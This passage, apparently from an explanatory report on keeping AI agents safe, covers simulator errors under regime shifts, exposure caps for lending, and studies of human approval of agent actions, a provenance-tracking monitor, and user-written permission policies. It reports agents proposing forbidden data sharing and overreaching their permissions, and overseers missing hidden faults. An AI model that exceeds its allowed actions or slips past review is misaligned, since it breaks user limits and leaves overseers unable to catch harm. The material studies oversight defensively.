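The demand errors were random and partly cancelled out, while every line's capacity was wrong in the same direction by the full amount. If a line's capacity is 100 megawatts in the model but hot weather has cut it to 80, an action that sends 90 megawatts through the line will pass the check and overload the line. Assuming a capacity of 80 all year would prevent this, but would also block safe actions in cooler weather.

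A regime shift can similarly make many figures wrong in the same direction. For the restaurant loans described earlier, a simulator that assumes 95% repayment predicts a profit of $70,000 on 1,000 loans. If only 60% are repaid, the lender loses $140,000. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Safe World Models* that planners tend to favour actions whose results a model overestimates, so good average accuracy does not make a simulator safe to rely on.

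The lender could instead require every plan to keep losses affordable at a 60% repayment rate, even when current data show 95%. If it could afford to lose $50,000, it would make at most 357 such loans. This exposure cap protects the lender only if a real crisis is no worse than the imagined one. Independent evidence, such as the electricity meter readings in Xia's tests, can also show when a simulator no longer matches reality.

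### Handing decisions to people

A person can stop an agent's unsafe action only if they recognise that it is unsafe. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of which were unsafe. In one example, an agent proposes to send a report to an approved auditor, but the report contains detailed invoices that the user had told the agent not to share.

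| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16 seconds | 55% | 92% |
| Exact command | 23 seconds | 43% | 90% |
| Command, user's instructions and full log | 39 seconds | 33% | 88% |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 33 seconds | 24% | 86% |

More information reduced unsafe approvals but roughly doubled the review time. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays could be due to chance. If five of 100 proposed loans were unsafe, a manager working at the rates for the last display would spend 55 minutes reviewing them, approve about one unsafe loan and reject about 13 good ones. A manager who rarely sees an unsafe loan may watch less carefully than these volunteers did.

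Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of attacks that led to an unsafe result fell from 43% to 5% for one agent.

Letting people write their own rules for an agent may be less effective than asking them to approve each action. Among the first 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), user-written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did. But people using individual approval still approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

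Human review is also labor-intensive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two systems with almost the same accuracy needed people to review 30% and 39% of their work to reach 76% reliability. It also describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden faults. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites a concern from 1983 that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails. For example, a manager who takes over lending in a recession may not have judged a loan for years.

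Whether people can respond in time depends on the task. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people spent an average of 14 to 24 seconds intervening, but the agents could not ask for help, so people had to notice problems themselves. A 33-second delay hardly matters for a monthly lending decision but is too long for the trading agent that reaches its borrowing limit in 20 seconds.

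Many requests can also arrive at once. On DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 agents bought the same coin within an hour, and one person would have needed about 14 hours to review those purchases at 33 seconds each. The system therefore needs a safe default action while requests are awaiting review. A lender can pause new loans, but on a power grid with an overloaded line, waiting may cause a failure.
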